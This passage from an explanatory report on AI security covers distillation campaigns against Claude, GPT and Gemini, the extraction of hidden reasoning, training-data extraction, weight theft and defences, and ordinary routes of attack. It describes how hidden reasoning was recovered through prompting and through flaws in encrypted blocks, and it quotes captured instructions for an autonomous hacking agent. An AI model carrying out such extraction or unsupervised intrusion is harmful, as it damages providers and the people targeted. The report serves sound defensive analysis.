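Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed how researchers judge such attacks. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Three measures of success were common. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target.

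A copy's accuracy can differ a great deal from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target. If the target and the copy each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly but make mistakes on different pictures, they agree on only 80. That copy would be good enough for someone who wants a rival product, but less useful to someone who wants to study the target's mistakes. Even 100% fidelity on ordinary pictures would not guarantee that attacks developed on the copy also work on the target.

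Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the attacks on image classifiers could be compared. Some attackers had pictures from the same source as the target's training data, while others had unrelated or artificial ones. Few papers stated a threat model, and some of those that did then tested a different one. Many attackers also start from a model already trained on similar data. Part of the copy's accuracy then comes from that earlier training, so anyone who measures only accuracy will overstate what the attack achieved. The same problem arises with chatbots, because a company that distils a rival's model normally starts with a capable model of its own.

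### What the answers reveal about the training data

Queries can also expose a model's training data. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training set. This works because models usually have a lower loss on their training examples. If a spam filter gives one email a 99.9% probability of being spam and similar emails about 90%, the attacker may guess that the filter was trained on that email. A more careful attacker trains several models, some with the record and some without, to estimate how much the record changes the output. Membership inference matters most when membership is itself secret, as with a model trained on the patients of one clinic.

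Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes began to output passages from its training data instead, and about $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 of them. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears often in their training data, so developers can remove duplicates. They can also block requests like this one, but the memorised text stays in the weights, where another prompt might still reach it.

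### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of copying one of OpenAI's models. Such accusations became common a year later. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes two from 12 February 2026. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese firms were reaching its models through unauthorised resellers and combining the answers with data cleaning and further training.

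Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, is the most detailed company account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What Anthropic says linked the traffic to the company |
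|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

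The companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Language models learn from trillions of tokens in their initial training, so 150,000 exchanges would add very little at that stage. They could matter in fine-tuning, for which the Shanghai project used only a fourteenth as many examples. It is not possible to tell from the count alone how much DeepSeek gained.

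On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the accusation in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed American models that each company had used. The agencies say that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

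### Portable reasoning

The campaigns increasingly targeted models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, including abandoned attempts and corrections, and these steps are more useful for training than the answer alone. Most large providers therefore show customers only a summary of them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by prompting Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Claude's reconstruction may not have matched its original steps, but a student model could still learn from it.

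Attackers later found a way to read the original reasoning. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and some providers avoid storing it by sending it to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer's program returns the block with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper, researchers fed blocks from the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote out the contents in plain text. The paper also reports that blocks developers had posted publicly contained 182 passwords, keys and similar credentials.

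People seem to have tried this outside the laboratory too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a burst of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. OpenAI said it had fully stopped the activity by 28 July. Some of the operators had taken encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to reveal it. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but it was unsure whether all the operators were connected. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

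The providers closed the route through weaker models but missed another. OpenAI's service can compress a long conversation into an encrypted summary, a step called compaction. The security company Xint found that it could hide one model's reasoning inside such a summary and have an older model repeat that reasoning word for word. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October 2026 and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw allowed distillation at scale, but it did not report training a model on what it had extracted.

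These attacks worked without breaking the encryption, because the service decrypted blocks for models or conversations that should never have received them. This was an ordinary design error that OpenAI could correct in the software around the model. Such a correction can't prevent distillation from visible answers, because customers pay to receive those answers.

### How good is the evidence?

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant the new versions of V3 that DeepSeek kept releasing during 2025, but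 then the campaign must have lasted longer than they say. Either way, distilling the listed models cannot explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

The agencies include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. This is odd because OpenAI gives away the model's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, and the Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

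These errors don't clear the accused companies, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly. Readers cannot check the rest, because the agencies and the AI companies have published conclusions and a few examples but not the underlying records. The two sources are also not fully independent. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and the prompts about imagined reasoning appear in both Anthropic's February account and the advisory, so the agencies probably relied in part on what the companies told them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference for which they present no direct evidence.

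Some Chinese developers report in their own papers that they train on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. The evidence that distillation is the core of their strategy is much weaker. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers, and nobody has published such a comparison for the models in dispute.

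Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation in finished models. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* describes an experiment from the August paper in which researchers gave several open models the first few words of reasoning captured from closed ones. On certain prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued in ways strikingly similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show the same resemblance to the Claude model. The researchers wrote that the result "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could, for example, have picked up the style from AI-written text on the web or from conversations that other people had collected.

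### Theft or a breach of terms?

None of the six accused companies replied to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, though Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. PC Gamer reported that the embassy had dismissed an April White House memo as "pure slander". In private talks in July, however, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, The Straits Times reports. They defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

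Critics also accuse the American companies of similar conduct. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and got no reply before publication. American developers also distil other companies' models. Thinking Machines reportedly generated some early training data for Inkling with other companies' models, including one of Moonshot's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called distillation an important principle of open-source development and warned against restricting it.

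The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether distillation is theft. Distillation itself is legal. Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, so a customer who does this without permission breaks a contract, but that alone doesn't make it theft. Copyright is a weak basis for calling it theft in the United States, where it protects only works with a human author. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and an owner loses that protection once the secret is out.

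US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, working out how a product works by studying it, but forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. A company that buys answers under its own name and learns from them is doing something close to reverse engineering, even if it breaks its contract. The case for calling it theft is stronger when a company opens thousands of accounts under false identities to extract reasoning the provider hides. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar distinction in July when he threatened sanctions against covert distillation that amounts to theft.

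### Defences against copying

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. It works well against an attacker with one account but badly against a network of accounts, because any limit low enough to stop the network would also stop most paying customers. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted come to fewer than 700 per account. In the July campaign against OpenAI, each user sent about four requests on average. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day.

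Providers therefore try to link accounts by looking for shared payment methods, synchronised activity, and thousands of variations on one prompt. A single such prompt proves little because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, every common method of distillation also has harmless uses. Detection depends on the pattern across many prompts, and one provider may see only part of it, so the agencies want AI companies, cloud services and resellers to share what they find. Linking accounts is probably the most useful of these defences. It raises the attacker's costs, but a reseller can replace a banned account with a new one. It also fails when a developer buys records of conversations from a third party whose users were entitled to have those conversations.

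The most contentious proposal in the advisory is to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The model might reason less deeply, reach the right answer by a different route, or vary its style. SecureWorld explains that distillers who knew of the change could find a way to avoid it, but honest customers wouldn't know about it either. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and that its detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It then flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of those who get worse answers are honest. A provider could reduce this harm by altering answers only after independent evidence links a group of accounts.

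Providers can also reveal less to everyone, for example by rounding a simple classifier's outputs. If the model with weights of 2 and −1 returned only one decimal place, the three answers would be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker would calculate weights of 1.8 and −0.8 and an offset of 0.4. The copy would be less exact but would still agree with the original on most inputs, and more queries would improve it. For a language model, hiding the reasoning deprives attackers of especially valuable training data, but it also makes answers harder for honest customers to check. OpenAI tested its latest protections with automated attacks that adapted to them. The average success rate in recovering hidden reasoning was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself and did not measure distillation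 from final answers.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In the version by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023), a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half for each new token, based on the token before it. The provider slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Ordinary text is about half green. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, that is (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2 standard deviations above the expected 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

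A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint preference for green tokens. In 2024, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues reported in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that they could detect this preference with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. This detection required access to the student's weights, which Chinese developers often publish. A distiller can weaken the pattern by having another model rephrase the answers before training on them. The watermark would not have prevented the copying, but it could give a provider evidence that outsiders can check, which the public case against the six companies still lacks.

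## How can a model's weights be stolen, and what protects them?

A thief who copies a model's weights file has the model itself, whereas a company that distils a rival's model gets a new model with only some of the original's abilities. The thief can run the stolen model on his own machines, where the owner cannot see his requests, refuse them or cut off his access.

### An unusual secret

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

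To use stolen weights, a thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers the weights fit into, and needs chips to run the model. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and the sizes of the stored matrices do reveal much of it.

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because training a new model does not stop the old one from working. The stolen copy does lose commercial value as algorithms improve. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $100 million model for about $35 million a year later. The danger from a model that can help someone build a biological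 weapon does not fade in the same way. Anthropic guards its weights partly because of this danger, since a thief could question the model without monitoring for as long as they liked.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, but it is a lot to send over a network unnoticed:

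| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Some developers therefore cap the traffic that can leave the systems where they keep weights. Anthropic introduced a preliminary cap in May 2025 and called it more experimental than its other new controls. It hopes eventually to set the cap so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. The company first had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also helped it to detect intruders.

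A bandwidth cap is practical because text takes up little data. A token is about four characters long, so a 10-megabit connection can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. A system could answer thousands of customers at once over that connection, while sending out its weights would take nine days.

An attacker can shorten the wait by rounding the weights to 4 bits each before sending them, which halves the file and often does little harm to the model. He can also send different parts from different machines. If the owner caps each of 100 machines at 10 megabits a second, together they can still send a gigabit a second, so the cap has to apply to their total. Even then, it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The owner also has to make exceptions to the cap, for instance to move a new model to another data centre, and an intruder will look for them.

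### Ways to reach the file

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and found evidence that attackers have used the great majority of them against digital systems of some kind. The list includes model extraction and distillation, but most of the other routes would be familiar to anyone who protects valuable files.

The most direct way to steal a model's weights is through an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who acts alone or whom someone has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the company. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. Developers can reduce this risk by letting most staff use a model only through software that returns answers and has no command for reading the weights. Anthropic requires the few who need the file itself to use a physical security key and give a written reason, and their permission expires after a limited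 time. A second person must also approve the access, so a corrupt employee needs either an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

An outsider can pose as an insider by stealing someone's login. A common method is a fake login page that collects the password. A hardware key defeats this because it responds only to the genuine site's address. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described two further measures. Logins with special privileges expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials from unapproved networks. An attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop may get past both, so the company also allows only approved programs to run on its devices.

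Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because developers rely on other people's software libraries, cloud services and staff. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the document of that name, they could query Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, for about two weeks. They did not reach its weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

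An attacker with physical access can bypass network defences. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that lets its owner remotely control the device it is plugged into. RAND's list of physical attacks ranges from planted devices to armed break-ins and military takeover. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk if the key was stored elsewhere.

Side channels can also leak parts of a model. An attacker who can measure how long a layer takes to run gets clues about its size, which is part of the model's architecture. Recovering the weights takes more work. For example, a chip may multiply an 8-bit weight by an input that the attacker knows, and draw slightly more power when the result contains more 1 bits. The weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can record the power use for many inputs, calculate what each value would have produced, and keep the one that best matches the measurements.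 The attacker then repeats the process for each remaining weight.

An attacker who used a side channel to extract one weight per second would need more than 31,000 years to extract a trillion weights. The method therefore suits a small model in a device he can hold much better than a chatbot in a data centre. But a side channel might also reveal an encryption key, which is usually only a few hundred or a few thousand bits long and could decrypt the whole file of weights. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

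### Five levels of security

RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can carry out more than 100 a year |
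| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 consists largely of ordinary good practice, such as storing weights only on servers and keeping their encryption keys in a dedicated system. SL3 adds software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, and a programme for detecting insider threats. SL4 includes isolated storage, a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data, and a ban on devices near the machines.

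RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who estimated how easily each class of attacker could use each of the 38 routes. The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but much less about what states can do. The levels are therefore expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by attacking real systems built to each one. RAND also says the levels are not a compliance standard, so a developer's claim to have reached SL3 is hard to check.

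*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic claims slightly less for itself. Its stricter security standard, ASL-3, aims to protect weights against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard does not cover states that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

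The definition depends on access, not skill, so the standard excludes theft by the employees best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic's two-person approval still hinders such people, but the company does not claim that it would stop them. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when the company widened it. Anthropic reported putting the standard into practice the same month.

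In August 2026 Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet keep out states with new attack methods. Its admission about its own systems is credible because it goes against the company's interest. Its view of competitors is less reliable, since it cannot inspect their defences. Alongside this statement it published a list of ten controls, including the traffic cap and two-person approval, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions may well be sensible, since the caveats could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the cap is.

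### What thieves have taken so far

After Representative Ro Khanna raised the subject in letters on 30 September 2026, Reuters wrote that few cases of weight theft are known. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online shortly after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the company had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaker did not need to break into its systems.

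The best-documented prosecution concerned confidential files rather than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors alleged in 2024 that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He allegedly copied material into Apple's Notes program, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. A colleague scanned his entry badge to make it look as if he was in the office. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A cap on outgoing data designed to stop weights from leaving would have let the files through, because 500 PDFs are much smaller than a terabyte.

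On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in a case that also concerned other secrets. The FBI accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. According to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a team that searches for surveillance equipment found it on 30 September. OpenAI believes he planted it a few days earlier and planned to place more. The company said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet ruled on the charge.

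In November, a Reuters investigation added that Alfozan had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. It also described years of complaints by OpenAI staff. Five people familiar with the matter said some had warned the company's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get at its technology. Most of the company's code was in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects. In 2023, after a hacker took details about GPT-4 from internal chat channels, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

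OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. If so, the complaints are better evidence of how well OpenAI protected its know-how than of how well it protected its weights. The same is true of a break-in in July 2026, when three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then into the shared repository. Another company, Cathedral Systems, said in late October that it had hacked Anthropic and reached chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged that the data accessed included business contacts and basic user records.

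These cases fit what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say about algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind better models. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The insights are small enough to pass on in conversation, and they are more useful than stolen weights to a rival building its next model. A thief who wants to catch up with a leading developer could reasonably target the insights first.

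The short list of known weight thefts is only modestly reassuring. Both leaks became known because somebody published the weights, whereas a state would probably run a stolen model in secret. RAND adds that state hackers often stay inside a network undetected for years, and that most of their operations never become public.

### Protection and research speed

A company can encrypt a model's weights on disk and on the network, but an ordinary computer must decrypt them in memory to run the model, and an administrator or an intruder with the same powers can copy them from there. Confidential computing keeps the memory encrypted as well, with a key held inside the processor. When a machine starts up, its processor sends a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if that program is on an approved list.

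Confidential computing protects the weights even from the company that owns the building, which matters to developers who rent machines from cloud providers. Mistakes in the approved program can still expose the weights, because the program has to handle them in readable form. So can an insider who is able to add a program to the approved list. RAND includes confidential computing in SL4 where suitable hardware is available.

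The approved list also slows research. Engineers like to change a program, run it and look inside when something goes wrong, and each step takes longer if every version needs approval. Two-person access causes delays too. If 200 researchers each asked for access twice a day and waited ten minutes for a colleague's approval, the company would lose about 67 working hours a day. This is a good reason to let most of them work through a restricted interface, which they can use without special permission.

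Anthropic wrote in 2025 that new checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine reviews. ASL-3 as a whole involved more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of the company's staff worked on security or related tasks. The higher security levels would be much more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication as ways to protect algorithmic insights, and say that companies may need government help. They expect protecting weights to restrict daily work less, because a company can keep the weights in one place.

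Competition discourages companies from accepting such delays. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI denies neglecting security, and according to one of Reuters' sources it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it argued that some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes with approval that the revised policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Because this is a recommendation rather than a commitment, each company remains free to wait for the others.

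### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights. RAND accepts that guarding individual copies of a model is pointless once it is public. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued, according to CBS News, that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix weaknesses. Defenders also need models as capable as those attackers use. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that summer, for example, Hugging Face investigated with open models because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

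ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, gives another reason. A model from an untrusted supplier may behave maliciously even on the user's own computer, so users need open models from developers they can trust. Withholding all good Western models would leave many of them with whatever else they could download.

But anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot see what people then do with the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open models are "effectively meaningless". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the companies' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the companies that signed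 the letter gain from open ones.

The case for openness is strongest for models that add little to what an attacker can already do. Keeping their weights secret mainly protects the developer's income, and the developer may prefer wide use. A strong reason not to release a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon is that nobody can recall its weights once they are published. A developer that withholds them can still publish them later if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

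The developer of an open model still has to guard its unreleased models, its training data and its customers' conversations. Its users also need to know that they have the genuine file and not a copy with a backdoor. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, but an intruder who takes over the download page can replace the fingerprint along with the weights. A digital signature is safer if the developer keeps the signing key elsewhere. A company that trains an open model further on private records should treat the new weights as confidential, because queries to a model can reveal what was in its training data. Anyone who attacks a system built on an open model has white-box access to that model, so the system's owner should choose defences that do not rely on hiding the weights.

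### When the intruder has AI

RAND's levels depend on skill being scarce. Criminals are at SL3 and leading state groups at SL4 because states have more skilled people, better tools and more time. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers using AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an intrusion. CyberScoop summarised the findings as showing that state hackers no longer have the skill advantage that once set them apart from lone criminals. In one of the cases, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

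If that is right, a system built to stop criminals may now face criminals who can do some of what RAND expected only states to do. The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for ten independent attempts and 87% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop others like it, but lower costs still favour the attacker by allowing more attempts. Reuters' sources said that the size and complexity of OpenAI's code may once have deterred intruders, but that AI agents can now search it for them.

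AI helps less with some methods of theft than with others. It cannot by itself plant a recorder behind a television or get a drive past a guard, and states keep other advantages, such as the power to pressure people and intercept equipment. The documented cases are mostly attacks on ordinary organisations, so they show that intrusion in general has become easier, but not how an AI-assisted group would fare against a well-guarded store of weights.

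Defenders also have AI, and OpenAI used its own models to trace the recorder to the engineer. But ekr thinks attackers currently have the advantage, because AI has become very good at finding and exploiting flaws and has so far made less progress in securing software. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become comparatively more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder.

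This is a reason for developers to start by strengthening controls that do not depend on the defender being more skilled than the attacker. If all outgoing traffic is capped at a total of 10 megabits per second, an intruder needs at least nine days to send out a terabyte, however good his software is. But he can use AI to hide for longer, so the developer also has to get better at detecting him within those nine days.

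## Do real attackers go for the model or for the software and hardware around it?

An intruder who wants a model's weights can use the same stolen passwords and unpatched servers as one who wants a customer database. If most attackers get in that way, an organisation might do better to spend its money on ordinary security and leave adversarial examples to researchers.

### The case against special treatment

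The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier made this case in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay on his site. One of his examples is a demonstration in which a model mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun. Someone who had hacked into that system could have swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle". The model would still recognise turtles, but the system would report each one as a gun. That is far easier than designing a turtle that fools the model, and it would work even on a model that no adversarial example could fool.

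Schneier compares machine-learning security with cryptography. Academics have spent decades finding weaknesses in ciphers, but attackers seldom attack the mathematics, because the software, networks and people around a cipher are much easier to exploit. He likewise expects that most attacks on machine-learning systems will not involve the machine-learning part. For example, anyone who could copy a model by querying it could more easily hack the computer that stores it.

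Schneier also conceded that machine learning is much less mathematically sound than cryptography. He granted that sending altered inputs is safer for an attacker than breaking into a network, because the attacker is using the system as its owner intended, and that such attacks may scale better than hacking computers one at a time. He therefore wanted the research to continue, and he predicted that the models would improve until the surrounding software was the weakest link.

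That improvement has been slow, and adaptive attacks still beat most defences. But this does not refute his main claim, which is about what attackers do, because a weak model is not much of a problem if nobody attacks it.

The label swap is less convincing because it assumes that the intruder is already inside the system, and getting inside may be the hard part. A spammer can reach the filter without breaking in, simply by sending an email.

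### Ordinary ways in

An image classifier relies on one library to unpack a compressed photograph into pixel values and another to do the model's arithmetic. Both are large programs, and a malformed file can sometimes make such a program overwrite its own memory. An attacker who finds such a bug may be able to crash the service or run commands on it, regardless of how the model would have classified the picture. Scanners and patches work on these implementation flaws as they do on those in any other software.

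Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. Python, the language most developers use to build models, has a standard format, pickle, for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs a system command. A criminal can take a working model, add a command that downloads a password stealer, and upload the result under a familiar name. The command runs as soon as the victim loads the file, before the model has processed any input. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relied on this format for years and made a restricted loader the default only in 2025. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of their layout.

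Switching to such a format removes the flaw but does not remove a backdoor in the model's numbers. Criminals may not need a backdoor, since the fake OpenAI model that reached first place on Hugging Face caused harm through an ordinary script.

A thief can also copy many models without querying them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite a 2021 study of phone apps in which 41% of those that used machine learning did not protect their models at all. Large chatbots are different because companies guard their weights but sell their answers. Contrary to what Schneier expected, the distillation campaigns against them used millions of queries, while few thefts of weights are known.

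Exposed servers are a third way in. People who run a model on their own server usually give it a network address so that other programs can send it prompts. If they forget to require a password, anyone who finds the address can use the model. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like such a server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the senders were looking for open models, trying stolen access keys or searching for configuration files.

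One group of operators sent the decoy the complete instructions for an AI agent, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to look for new targets, break in through common web frameworks, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, using about 74 tools described in the request. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a string, which contained a script for installing mining software. The script was written to look for folders belonging to a program that streams video from cameras, and to hide the miner in the first one it found. Symantec captured the agent's instructions and the script but ran neither.

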